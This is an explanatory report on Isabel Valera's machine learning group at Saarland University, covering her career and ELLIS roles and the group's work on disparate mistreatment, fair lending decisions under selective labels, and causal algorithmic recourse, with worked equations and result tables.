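# Isabel Valera's research group: its doctoral students and its influence on human-centric machine learning

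## The group, its funding and its place in ELLIS

Isabel Valera's research group is the machine learning group of Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany. It works on fair, interpretable and robust machine learning, and according to the university it has recently studied decisions about hiring, pre-trial bail and loan approval. The group is known for two ideas, disparate mistreatment and causal recourse. Disparate mistreatment occurs when a classifier's error rates differ between groups of people, for instance when it rejects creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Causal recourse recommends actions that someone turned down by an automated system could take to reverse the decision. It uses a model of cause and effect to work out what else each action would change.

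The paper on disparate mistreatment appeared in 2017, two years before Valera had an independent group, so she brought the idea to the group with her. Her work on causal recourse dates from her time in Tübingen, where she worked with Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and the doctoral student Amir-Hossein Karimi. All three co-wrote *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020).

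Both ideas belong to human-centric machine learning, which means designing and judging machine learning systems by their effects on the people they decide about or work with. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) has a research group of that name under Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, who won a European grant of 1.49 million euros for the subject. The project summary in MPI-SWS's *News 2020* (2020) contrasts this approach with the older practice of building algorithms to decide alone, from passively collected data. A human-centric credit score would also have to account for how applicants react to it and how human decisions feed back into the data. When studying discrimination, researchers compare protected groups, which are groups of people who share an attribute, such as sex or race, that should not be a basis for discrimination.

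### From Madrid to Saarbrücken

Valera took a master's degree in 2012 and a doctorate in 2014 at the University Carlos III in Madrid, then held postdoctoral posts at MPI-SWS and the University of Cambridge, according to her university biography, *Isabel Valera*. At MPI-SWS she had a two-year Humboldt fellowship, which brings researchers from abroad to Germany. MPI-SWS's *Isabel Valera and Rijurekha Sen awarded Humboldt fellowships* places her in a new group called Learning in Networks. Saarland Informatics Campus's *Isabel Valera becomes full professor at Saarland University* calls her a former postdoc of the Human-Centric Machine Learning group, apparently the same group under a later name.

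Valera moved to Tübingen in the second half of 2017 and led a research group inside Schölkopf's department. On 1 July 2019 she became head of a new, independent group, the Probabilistic Learning Group, according to the research consortium Cyber Valley's announcement, *Isabel Valera leitet die neue unabhängige Forschungsgruppe Probabilistic Learning am MPI-IS*. Part of the group's funding came from a Max Planck fellowship for women in science and a German Research Foundation award through the University of Tübingen's machine learning cluster. Its stated research programme was already close to her present one. The group wanted to develop fair methods that could model messy data collected over time and estimate the uncertainty of their predictions. Valera's page at the Tübingen institute, *Isabel Valera*, also lists interpretable results as a goal, "to include humans in the loop".

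Valera took up the Saarland chair in April 2020, according to *4.5 million euros in EU funding for Saarbrücken computer science research* (Meyer zu Tittingdorf, 2022). It is less clear when her Tübingen group closed, because according to her biography she led it "until the end of the year", with no year given. The two posts may well have overlapped, so a paper from around 2020 could come from either group. She also holds an adjunct post at MPI-SWS, which has a site in Saarbrücken.

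### Who counts as a student of the group

The move matters more because a doctorate at a Max Planck institute works differently from one in a university department. The Max Planck Society does not award doctoral degrees, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Students do their research at the institute, under one of its scientists, and receive the degree from a partner university. The institute's main doctoral school, the *International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems*, links it to the universities of Tübingen and Stuttgart and dates from 2017, according to Cyber Valley.

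The Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems offers a separate route to a doctorate. Each student has one adviser at ETH Zurich and one in Germany, and spends twelve months at the location that isn't their main base. ETH awards the degree, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of machine learning researchers with local units, research programmes and a joint doctoral programme. According to ELLIS's *PhD & Postdoc Program Details*, the network does not employ or fund doctoral students, but gives those who have a position elsewhere a second adviser and a certificate. On the academic track, the two advisers must work in different European countries, and the student spends at least six months with the second. An industry track pairs a university with a company, and an interdisciplinary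 track pairs an ELLIS researcher with a tenured academic from outside AI.

A list of Valera's students drawn from Saarland's degree records could leave out people she supervised in Tübingen. Supervision is a better test of who counts as her student, but when a thesis has two advisers, it is hard to credit its ideas to one of them. The group seems to have continued through her move to Saarland. In the winter of 2021/22, Valera taught Saarland University's *Causethical ML Seminar* (2021) with Karimi, Miriam Rateike and Pablo Sánchez-Martín. The group's member list names sixteen people besides Valera. Four of them, including Karimi, have no office there, which suggests that the list includes some former members.

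### Valera's roles in ELLIS

Valera is a Fellow of ELLIS, the senior of its two elected ranks, and was previously a Scholar, the junior rank. ELLIS's *Guidelines for Evaluating Fellow and Scholar Nominations* describe Fellows as normally more than ten years past the doctorate. Only directors of units and programmes can nominate candidates. Existing Fellows of another country and nationality then score each candidate out of 6, and ELLIS expects an overall score of at least 4. As a very rough guide, Fellows have an h-index of 25 or more (25 papers with at least 25 citations each), with a median of 54. Candidates must also show some effect outside academia and real collaboration with ELLIS researchers in other units.

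According to ELLIS, Fellows act as ambassadors, advise on how the network should grow, supervise doctoral students and select new Fellows. As a Fellow, Valera belongs to the Saarbrücken unit, one of the network's local research hubs, and to the Robust Machine Learning programme, which links researchers by subject across countries. Fellows may also launch and lead units, but ELLIS describes Valera as a Fellow and does not mention a directorship.

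Fellows can advise students in the ELLIS doctoral programme, and Valera has recruited through it. In *(Funded) Postdoc and PhD positions in robust and society-aware ML in Germany*, Valera (2023) offered doctoral students three years of initial funding and told them to apply through the group's website, the ELLIS programme or both. The notice does not include the number of students who joined through ELLIS.

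ELLIS published *Spotlight on Isabel Valera* on 12 November 2025 as part of a campaign about women in the network. The profile briefly lists her affiliations and research topics and quotes her reason for taking part: "We need to improve the visibility of women in the field".

ELLIS also runs a programme called *Human-centric Machine Learning*, set up in 2019. It aims to make algorithmic decisions transparent, accountable, interpretable and fair, in a form that lawyers and engineers can certify. Much of Valera's research fits that description, but she formally belongs to the Robust programme. *Bias and Fairness*, an ELLIS list of experts for journalists, puts Gomez-Rodriguez under the human-centric programme and does not include Valera. The list covers people available for comment, so her absence is weak evidence about membership.

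Valera's clearest link to ELLIS's human-centric programme is an online workshop on "causethical" (causal and ethical) machine learning, held on 26 July 2021. It examined fairness, explainability, robustness, privacy and accountability through questions of cause and effect. ELLIS (2021) lists the human-centric and robust programmes among the workshop's three co-organisers. Valera was an organiser from the robust programme, and Karimi and Rateike handled enquiries. Her documented part in ELLIS's human-centric work is therefore as an organiser of a shared event, not as an office-holder.

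### Cause and effect in two equations

The causal side of the group's research rests on a small vocabulary. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Suppose a bank looks at an applicant's yearly salary and her savings, both in thousands of euros, and suppose that salary affects savings but savings do not affect salary:

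salary = U₁

savings = 0.3 × salary + U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the noise terms. An applicant with a salary of 40 and savings of 15 must have U₂ = 15 − 12 = 3, which means she has 3 more in savings than her salary alone would account for.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which replaces its equation. If everyone's salary is set to 50, the first equation becomes "salary = 50", the second stays the same, and each person's savings become 15 + U₂. If a relative instead gives the applicant enough to bring her savings to 20, the second equation becomes "savings = 20" and her salary stays at 40. Ordinary statistics would miss this difference, because the pattern in the bank's records is only that people with larger savings tend to earn more, which doesn't show that a gift leaves salary unchanged.

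A counterfactual describes what would have happened to one particular person had something been different. Finding what this applicant would have saved on a salary of 50 means recovering her noise term from the facts (U₂ = 3), replacing the salary equation with the new value, and recalculating her savings, which gives 0.3 × 50 + 3 = 18. The counterfactual uses her own noise term, whereas the intervention describes what happens across everyone, with their varying noise terms.

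No bank has the equations that describe how salary affects savings, so someone has to assume which variable causes which and estimate the rest from data. The estimate can be wrong if a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor such as family wealth, raises both salaries and savings. The group has recently put much of its effort into causal generative models, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce the data and can also be used to answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

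### Society-Aware Machine Learning and the Darmstadt cluster

That work now falls largely under Society-Aware Machine Learning (SAML), which Valera runs on a Starting Grant of 1.5 million euros from the European Research Council (grant 101040177). Meyer zu Tittingdorf reported that researchers in Saarbrücken won three of the four Starting Grants awarded to computer scientists in Germany in that round. The project's first reporting period began in February 2023.

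In the description of her funded project, CORDIS's *A society-aware approach for fair algorithms*, Valera writes that technology owners have dominated the design of ethical machine learning, and that critics see this work as a strategy to avoid enforceable law. She proposes an alternative that involves the owners who design an algorithm, the consumers it affects and the regulators who set the rules. The method should measure each party's goal, such as profit, access to information or a low risk of social polarisation.

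CORDIS's *Society-Aware Machine Learning* lists three formal objectives. The first is to develop a framework that explicitly accounts for every party's goals. The second is to find "consensual" algorithms that make all parties better off. The third is to apply the methods to known ethical problems, namely unfair decisions and the polarisation that social media recommendations may cause.

In a loan decision, the bank might aim for profit, the applicant for the benefit of the loan, and the regulator for a measure of fairness. These goals are measured in different units, so the project built a way to compare them and trade one off against another. Saarland University's *Society-Aware Machine Learning (SAML)* describes exploring Pareto-optimal trade-offs, in which no party can gain without another losing. Decisions also change the population over time, because receiving a loan changes a person's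 position. The group models this as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe how choices change the state of a system step by step. Here, the state is the distribution of characteristics among applicants. An algorithm then looks for a lending policy that leads to a fair state chosen in advance, while earning the bank as much as possible along the way.

Valera counts DeCaFlow, a causal generative model that copes with hidden confounders, as a breakthrough. The user must supply observational data and an assumed diagram of which variables cause which. When the usual rules for calculating effects are not enough, the model uses proxy variables, which are recorded quantities that carry some information about the hidden factor. According to the abstract that Valera reproduces, a single trained model gives correct estimates for every causal question that those rules can answer, and it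 outperformed existing methods in tests that included a dataset with three hidden confounders and hundreds of causal questions.

SAML's first report covers fair decisions in much more detail than polarisation, for which it lists no results. So far, the project mostly represents the parties in a model, using utilities that the researchers defined and measured from data. The report gives no example of a lender, its applicants and a regulator agreeing on an algorithm, which would be the harder test of the plan's "consensual" part.

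Valera also belongs to the core team of Reasonable Artificial Intelligence, a Cluster of Excellence (a large German research consortium with competitive public funding) led by TU Darmstadt. *Isabel Valera involved in the Cluster of Excellence "Reasonable Artificial Intelligence"* (Saarland Informatics Campus, 2025) describes her as an external scientist. The cluster aims to develop AI systems that use fewer resources, protect data, keep improving and reason better in unfamiliar situations. These goals are broader than fairness, and the cluster gives Valera's group a partner outside its usual field.

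### What Valera says trustworthy machine learning needs

When she won the SAML grant, Valera said that society needs algorithms "that take into account the interests of all parties affected" to avoid discrimination in lending, hiring and advertising. That goes further than the aim Cyber Valley reported in 2019, which was to translate what the law considers fair into a mathematical formula. Under SAML, the regulator is one of the parties, and the algorithm is also meant to serve the goals of the people it affects.

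Valera has been more cautious about causality than its prominence in her work might suggest. In her workshop talk *Causality and fairness in ML*, Valera (2021) said that causal approaches could help people reason about where unfairness comes from, but need strong assumptions that make them hard to use. In another talk, *Causethical ML*, she proposed causal generative models as a remedy for some of these practical limits and discussed the open problems in designing them. She returned to the same limits in Munich in June 2025, in *Practical Causal Reasoning as a Means for Ethical ML* (Valera, 2025). *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth et al., 2025), which Schölkopf co-authored, argues more boldly that causal methods can help reconcile fairness, privacy, robustness, accuracy and explainability. Valera's caution seems justified as long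 as causal diagrams have to be drawn by hand.

There are few interviews with Valera. The Saarland podcast PolL has one, in German and English, on bias in decisions about jobs and credit and on algorithms that represent everyone with a stake in them. A search for interviews in English, German and Spanish found no statement by her on catastrophic AI risk. The closest is a job notice, Valera (2025), *Tenure track professorship on "AI for People and Society" in Saarbrücken (Germany)*, which lists human-AI alignment and the regulation of emerging technologies among the fields the campus was hiring in but doesn't give her own view of such risks.

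## Disparate mistreatment and the group's work on fair decisions

The term "disparate mistreatment" dates from Valera's postdoctoral years at MPI-SWS, before she had her own group. Zafar, Valera and colleagues introduced it in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016), which they presented at the World Wide Web Conference in April 2017. All four authors worked at the institute, and the paper later became part of Zafar's doctoral thesis.

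Anti-discrimination laws typically distinguish two kinds of unfairness. Disparate treatment means that a decision changes with a person's protected attribute, such as sex, when everything else stays the same. Disparate impact means that decisions benefit one group more often than another. Measuring disparate impact ignores whether the decisions were correct, which is useful when past decisions are untrustworthy. But when the true outcomes are available, requiring equal approval rates can mean turning down qualified people. Zafar and colleagues therefore proposed comparing a classifier's mistakes across groups.

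Let y be the true outcome (1 or −1), ŷ the prediction and z the group (0 or 1). A classifier avoids disparate mistreatment in its false positive rate if

P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 0, y = −1) = P(ŷ ≠ y | z = 1, y = −1)

This condition means that, among people whose true outcome is negative, the classifier is wrong equally often in both groups. Changing y = −1 to y = 1 gives the same condition for the false negative rate, and dropping y gives it for the overall error rate. The paper also defines the false discovery rate, which is the share of positive predictions that are wrong, and the false omission rate, which is the share of negative predictions that are wrong.

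Suppose a court uses a classifier to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend, and tries it on two groups of 100 defendants. In each group, 50 later reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, flagged | 40 | 25 |
| Reoffend, not flagged (false negatives) | 10 | 25 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged (false positives) | 20 | 5 |
| Do not reoffend, not flagged | 30 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
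| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 5/50 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 25/50 = 50% |

Accuracy is the same in both groups, but a law-abiding member of group A is four times as likely to be misclassified. Which error rate matters most depends on the decision. For bail, Zafar and colleagues suggest equal false positive rates, because jailing an innocent person is worse than releasing a guilty one. For loans, they suggest equal false negative rates, so that creditworthy people in one group aren't refused more often than those in another.

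### How the method works

A classifier such as logistic regression draws a boundary through the space of people's features and makes a prediction based on which side a person falls on. Training picks the boundary with the lowest loss, a smooth measure of error. The loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so an algorithm can follow the slope down to the lowest point.

The most direct way to add fairness is to allow only boundaries whose error rates differ between groups by less than some tolerance. This makes training difficult because an error rate is based on a count, so it stays flat as the boundary moves and jumps when the boundary crosses a person, leaving no slope to follow. The problem is also no longer convex, which MPI-SWS's *Lecture 5* lists as the key technical challenge in this kind of training.

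Zafar and colleagues limited a covariance instead. Let d(x) be the distance from the boundary of a person with features x, counted as positive on the side where the classifier predicts 1. For each person in the training data, they calculate

g = min(0, y × d(x))

If the prediction is right, y and d(x) have the same sign and g is zero. If it is wrong, g is negative, and it is more negative the further the person lies on the wrong side. To cover only false positives, they set g to zero for everyone whose true outcome is positive. Training must then keep the covariance between group and mistakes,

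(1/N) × Σ (z − z̄) × g,

between −c and c, where N is the number of people, z̄ is the average of z, and c is a small number that sets how strict the constraint is. A covariance near zero means that neither group has larger mistakes on average. This is only a stand-in for equal error rates, since a few bad misses in one group can offset many near misses in the other.

The new constraint isn't convex either, but it is a difference of two convex functions. Because z takes only two values, the sum splits into one part per group, with opposite signs, and each part curves in a single direction. A standard procedure replaces the non-convex part with a straight-line approximation, solves the resulting easier problem, and repeats from the new solution. Zafar and colleagues say such procedures work well in practice but don't guarantee the best possible boundary.

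The training data must include each person's group, but the trained classifier doesn't need that information to make decisions. A lender could therefore both avoid disparate treatment and reduce disparate mistreatment.

### The COMPAS experiment

The main test on real data used records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The news organisation ProPublica had collected them to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores people's risk of reoffending. Zafar and colleagues used the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants. Within two years, 52% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. The researchers trained their own classifiers on a random half of the records and tested them on the other half.

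Ordinary logistic regression had an accuracy of 66.8%. Its false positive rate was 35% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants, while its false negative rate was 31% for Black defendants and 61% for white defendants. It therefore tended to overestimate the risk from Black defendants and underestimate the risk from white defendants. The table shows the results when the researchers constrained both rates. Each gap is the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants, in percentage points.

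| Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 66.8% | 18 | −30 |
| Covariance constraint (Zafar and colleagues) | 66.1% | 3 | −11 |
| Simple baseline with heavier penalties | 66.0% | 1 | −9 |
| Correction after training (Hardt and colleagues) | 64.5% | −1 | −1 |

The covariance constraint removed most of the unfairness and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the simple baseline, which retrains the classifier with increasingly heavy penalties for mistakes about the worse-treated group, left both gaps slightly smaller. Zafar and colleagues attributed the remaining gaps to the small training set of 2,639 people. All the methods used race as an input, so the experiment couldn't test the constraint's main claimed advantage, which is that the classifier doesn't need a person's group as an input.

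The evidence for that advantage comes from artificial data, where leaving out the protected attribute lowered accuracy by roughly five points. The artificial data also showed that equalising only one error rate can make the other less equal. In a case where one group was harder to classify, equalising false negative rates widened the gap in false positive rates from 25 points to 55. Constraining both rates nearly closed both gaps, but accuracy fell from 80% to 69%.

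### Equalized odds and the impossibility results

The method in the last row of the table comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which appeared in the same month as the first version of Zafar and colleagues' paper. Its criterion, equalized odds, requires the prediction to be independent of the group once the true outcome is fixed. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates across groups. The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate, so equalized odds amounts to avoiding disparate mistreatment in both false positive and false negative rates. Zafar and colleagues call the two notions equivalent and the work concurrent. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which in lending requires only that people who would repay a loan have the same chance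 of getting one in each group.

The two teams differ more in how they reach the goal. Hardt and colleagues correct the output of a trained classifier without changing the classifier itself. For each group, they work out which pairs of false positive and true positive rates can be achieved by changing some predictions, at random if necessary. They then choose the pair with the lowest loss that is achievable for both groups. This works even for a purchased score whose inner workings are secret. However, it requires using the person's group when the decision is made, which privacy rules or laws against disparate treatment may prohibit.

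That advantage of Zafar and colleagues' approach is open to challenge. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) examines methods that use the protected attribute in training but not in decisions. It argues that if other features reveal a person's group, such a method can use those features as substitutes and still treat the groups differently. The argument is mainly about equal selection rates, but it seems to apply to error rates too.

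A more basic limit comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and from Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. They showed that when the groups' base rates differ, meaning the shares of people with a positive outcome, a classifier can't in general have equal false positive and false negative rates and also make equally reliable predictions for each group. The exceptions are trivial or perfect classifiers. The reason is arithmetic. If p is the base rate, counting the four kinds of result gives

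false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

where FDR is the false discovery rate and FNR the false negative rate. Take the COMPAS base rates of 52% and 39%, and suppose both groups have a false discovery rate of 35% and a false negative rate of 40%. The false positive rates then have to be 35% and 21%.

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out equalising all five of their error rates at once. It still allows equal false positive and false negative rates, and Hardt and colleagues' method came within about a point of achieving them on the COMPAS data. But whoever designs the system has to decide which errors matter most, and can't defend that choice as the only fair one.

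### From fair predictions to fair decisions

All of these measures require data on actual outcomes. But a bank only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them, and a court only finds out whether defendants reoffend on bail if it releases them, which is known as the selective labels problem. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues studied how this problem affects fairness and profit. Valera was the last author, and the first version appeared a few months before she had an independent group.

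In one simulation, Kilbertus and colleagues modeled a new bank that needs at least 70% of its loans to be repaid. The bank first lends to everyone above some credit score, trains a model on those borrowers, and then uses the model to decide about everyone. They drew 10,000 scores from a population that was 80% white and 20% Black, and tried starting cutoffs from 500 to 800. With cutoffs of 650 or higher, the model's decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. They also proved that a bank that starts out too strict will never find the best rule if each new rule rejects everyone the previous one would have rejected.

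Their remedy is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of a positive decision. The bank then weights borrowers to correct for their uneven chances. A borrower who had a 10% chance of a loan counts ten times, to stand in for similar applicants the bank turned away. In one version, the bank accepts everyone it expects to repay and runs a lottery only among the rest.

On the COMPAS data, exploring policies had earned more in total than fixed cutoffs after about 100 of 200 rounds. They also had smaller gaps in release rates between racial groups, even without a fairness constraint. The experiment treats the recorded outcomes as complete, although the authors think selective labels probably affect these outcomes too. Random decisions that might be acceptable for small loans are much harder to defend for bail, so the authors call for a wider debate on their ethics.

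Kilbertus and colleagues measured fairness by demographic parity, or equal rates of positive decisions, instead of error rates. Disparate mistreatment would be harder to measure in this setting, because the bank doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid.

The method also discards everything the bank knows about rejected applicants. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) introduced FairAll, a method that uses this data. FairAll first trains a neural network on people's features alone, to summarise each person with as little information as possible about their group. It then learns a decision policy over 200 rounds, using data from people with and without known outcomes. The starting policy was harsh and revealed outcomes for only 10–18% of people.

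On the COMPAS data, FairAll scored 6.2 for utility accumulated during learning, against 3.6 for the earlier approach and 4.6 for a version of that approach with no fairness constraint. The average gap in positive decisions was 10.4 percentage points, against 10.8 and 14.6 for the other two. The gain in utility over the earlier fair method is convincing, but the gain in fairness is within the variation between runs. FairAll also relies on the strong assumption that the quality the decision-maker cares about, such as a student's potential, is equally distributed across groups even if the recorded outcomes are not.

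### Changing populations, loan terms and competing interests

FairAll assumes that decisions do not change the population. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) drops this assumption. It introduces SAML, a method for steering lending towards a fair state. The policy SAML finds stays fixed over time and works from any starting point.

In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) studied the size, length and interest rate of loans as well as their approval. They used a causal model to estimate what terms borrowers would have received if their sex had been different, and whether those terms would have changed repayment. They found possible discrimination in loan terms in four lending datasets.

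In the most recent step, part of the SAML project, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) question whether fairness should be about predictions at all. *First-See-Then-Design* assigns one utility, such as profit, to the decision-maker and another to the people affected. A "social planner" then judges how the second utility is spread across groups. An egalitarian planner wants the smallest gap between groups, while a Rawlsian planner, named after the philosopher John Rawls, wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible. The method calculates the best available compromises before anyone commits to a fairness rule.

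The choice of planner can greatly affect how much utility the decision-maker keeps. In an example with German credit data, policies with separate rules for each group could satisfy the Rawlsian planner while keeping about 98% of the bank's maximum utility. Closing the egalitarian gap completely left the bank with less than 75%.

Gupta and colleagues also found a new use for random decisions. A lottery near the cutoff can achieve compromises between those possible with fixed cutoffs. They scored each type of policy from 0 to 1 by how wide and favourable its range of compromises was. With an egalitarian planner and one rule for everybody, lotteries raised the score from 0.01 to 0.30 on test data from the lender Home Credit, but the score stayed at 0.16 on hospital data about sepsis. With a Rawlsian planner, lotteries rarely made much difference.

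Separate rules for each group did better than shared ones, but they bring back the disparate treatment that the 2017 method was meant to avoid. The researchers also chose the utilities themselves, though they argue that the general pattern doesn't depend on the exact values.

The group has also tested language models on loan decisions. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten open models loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States. None beat logistic regression when the data was in the default format, without worked examples. The models, which included Llama 3 and Gemma 2, are now well out of date, so this comparison is weak evidence about current systems. The study also found that the format of the data affects both accuracy and fairness, which may remain true of newer models.

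### How far the idea spread

Comparing error rates between groups is now a standard way to measure fairness, but usually under the names Hardt and colleagues introduced. For instance, *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) defines equal false positive and false negative rates as equalized odds and credits Hardt and colleagues. Two widely used open-source toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, also have functions named after equalized odds. Even Valera's group often follows this convention. Azime and colleagues use equal opportunity as a fairness measure and cite Hardt and colleagues for it, without mentioning the 2017 paper. Majumdar and colleagues cite both papers.

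Not every use of equalized odds should therefore be counted as influence from Valera's work. Two teams arrived at the same criterion at about the same time, and it would probably have become standard without the 2017 paper. That paper's more distinctive contributions are the wider set of error rates and a way to constrain them during training. These reached people outside the institute. For example, Kvitca (2021) presented the paper in a course on machine learning security and privacy at Northeastern University, though a course presentation is a modest sign of uptake. The term "disparate mistreatment" is clearly less widely used than the criterion.

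The work on selective labels, the problem of learning only from accepted cases, has a separate line of influence. The problem already had its name when Kilbertus and colleagues connected it to fairness and showed why a lender needs to explore. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) cites their paper.

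## Causal recourse: from explaining a decision to changing it

Besides her work on fair decisions, which compares groups of people, Valera is well known for research on what an individual could do after an automated system turns them down.

Most methods begin with a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to a person's recorded features that would have changed the decision. Let x₀ be her actual features, h the classifier, and dist a measure of how far apart two sets of features are. The nearest counterfactual explanation is the solution x to

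minimise dist(x, x₀) subject to h(x) ≠ h(x₀)

Designers usually add limits on x, for example that nobody can get younger.

### Finding the nearest counterfactual

Earlier methods for this problem handled only certain types of classifier, or couldn't guarantee that they had found the nearest answer. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduced MACE, a method that avoids both problems. Valera was the last author, and the first version of the paper appeared about two months before her group became independent.

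MACE turns the classifier and the distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, into logical formulas. In a decision tree, for instance, each path from the root to a leaf becomes one clause. A standard logic solver then checks whether any set of features within a distance of 0.5 would receive the opposite decision. If so, MACE tries 0.25, and if not, 0.75. Ten such halvings bring the answer to within 0.001 of the smallest possible distance. A search that finds nothing proves that no counterfactual exists within the distance tested.

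Karimi and colleagues tested MACE on income, credit and reoffending data, using 500 people with negative predictions for each combination of classifier and distance measure. MACE always found a plausible explanation, while a competing method for linear classifiers found one for at most 18% of people in the income data. When competing methods did find one, MACE's explanations were closer to the person's actual features, by an average of 70% for income, 75% for credit and 21% for reoffending.

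The explanations can also expose a questionable classifier. For a random forest trained on the income data, 84% of the nearest explanations under one distance measure involved a change of age. MACE's main practical drawback is its speed. *NICE* (2021), which presents a competing method, leaves MACE out of its comparison because the solver is slow and the code encodes categories in an incompatible way.

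One of MACE's examples shows a deeper problem. The classifier predicted that a bank customer would default. One explanation was that the prediction would have been different if he had a graduate degree, no outstanding bill and a recent payment of $390. But a degree takes years, and would probably change his income as well.

### Why the nearest counterfactual can be the wrong advice

Algorithmic recourse means recommending actions a person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Earlier methods took these actions directly from the explanation. If the nearest counterfactual has $5,000 more in savings, the advice is to save $5,000 more. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) objected that this treats every feature as if it could change without affecting the others.

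Such advice can require too much, or fail altogether. In one example from Karimi and colleagues, a farming team learns that a rice field at a higher altitude would have had a better yield. But the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres, so moving the field might not help. The researchers proved that, in general, advice taken from an explanation is guaranteed to work only if the features a person acts on don't affect other features.

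Their alternative, causal recourse, searches for the cheapest action instead of the nearest set of features. It treats an action A as an intervention in a structural causal model, the set of cause-and-effect equations introduced earlier, and solves

minimise cost(A) subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x₀)

where A must be something the person can do, and x_A is her features after she has done it. Calculating x_A takes the same three steps as the counterfactual in the first section: recovering her noise terms (abduction), replacing the equations of the variables she acts on (action) and recalculating the rest (prediction).

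If the noise is added on, as in the savings equation, the last step simplifies to taking the old value of each variable she doesn't act on and adding the difference made by the changes in its causes.

### The loan example

Suppose an applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in savings. The bank's rule is

score = salary + 5 × savings − 225,000

and it rejects negative scores. Hers is −25,000. As before, savings = 0.3 × salary + U₂.

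Her noise term is U₂ = 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. If she raises her salary to $85,000, her savings become 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. Her score is then 85,000 + 140,000 − 225,000 = 0.

| Advice | Salary | Savings assumed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $75,000 | $25,000 | −25,000 |
| Raise salary, ignoring its effect on savings | $100,000 | $25,000 | 0 |
| Raise savings only | $75,000 | $30,000 | 0 |
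| Raise salary, including its effect on savings | $85,000 | $28,000 | 0 |

Each extra dollar of salary adds 2.5 points to the score, 1 directly and 1.5 through savings, so a $10,000 raise is enough. Someone who followed the advice to earn $100,000 would have $32,500 in savings and a score of 37,500, far more than needed.

The paper's figures need small corrections. All three remedies give a score of exactly zero, so they only work if the bank approves at zero, which the paper's rule leaves open. The salary rise is 13.3%, not 14% as the paper states. Karimi and colleagues also calculate that the $5,000 rise in savings is about twice as large a change as the $10,000 rise in salary, because they divide each change by the feature's range in the data, and salaries vary much more than savings. Dividing by the standard deviations from their simulation instead gives a ratio of about 1.6, so the salary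 rise is still the smaller change.

They also tried the method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man with a loan of $1,938, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years. Causal recourse suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. Among 50 rejected applicants, advice based on explanations required on average 39% more effort than causal recourse for logistic regression, and 65% more for a decision tree. But the researchers estimated the causal equations from the data and then assumed they were true when calculating effort. Under that assumption, causal recourse can't do worse, because its search includes the actions that explanations suggest. The experiment therefore measures how large the advantage is if the equations are correct, but doesn't test whether they are correct.

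### When the equations or the causal graph are uncertain

No bank knows the true causal equations. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without these equations, nobody can in general guarantee recourse if an action affects other features, regardless of the amount or type of data.

The proof uses two models that produce identical data. In both, a noise term U is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. Under certain conditions, a feature equals U in one model and K − U in the other. The feature therefore has the same distribution across the population in both models, even in a randomised experiment. But for a person whose noise term is 0, one model predicts a value of 0 after the action and the other predicts K. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the action, so no data can show which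 model is right.

Karimi and colleagues proposed two ways to find advice that will probably work. One averages over many possible equations, assuming the noise is additive and follows a bell curve. It recommends an action only if the expected score exceeds the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. The other makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the action's average effect on people who match the individual on the features that the action doesn't affect.

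They tested both on simulated loan applicants, modelled on the German credit data, for whom they knew the true equations. The table shows the results when the bank used logistic regression. Cost is the size of the change as a percentage of the features' ranges.

| Method | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Single linear estimate | 19% | 15.4 |
| Single flexible estimate | 41% | 15.6 |
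| Average over possible equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The changes recommended from a single estimate seem to be slightly too small, so they often fall just short of reversing the decision. The difference was much smaller with other classifiers. The linear estimate worked for 80% of people when the classifier was a neural network and for 94% when it was a random forest.

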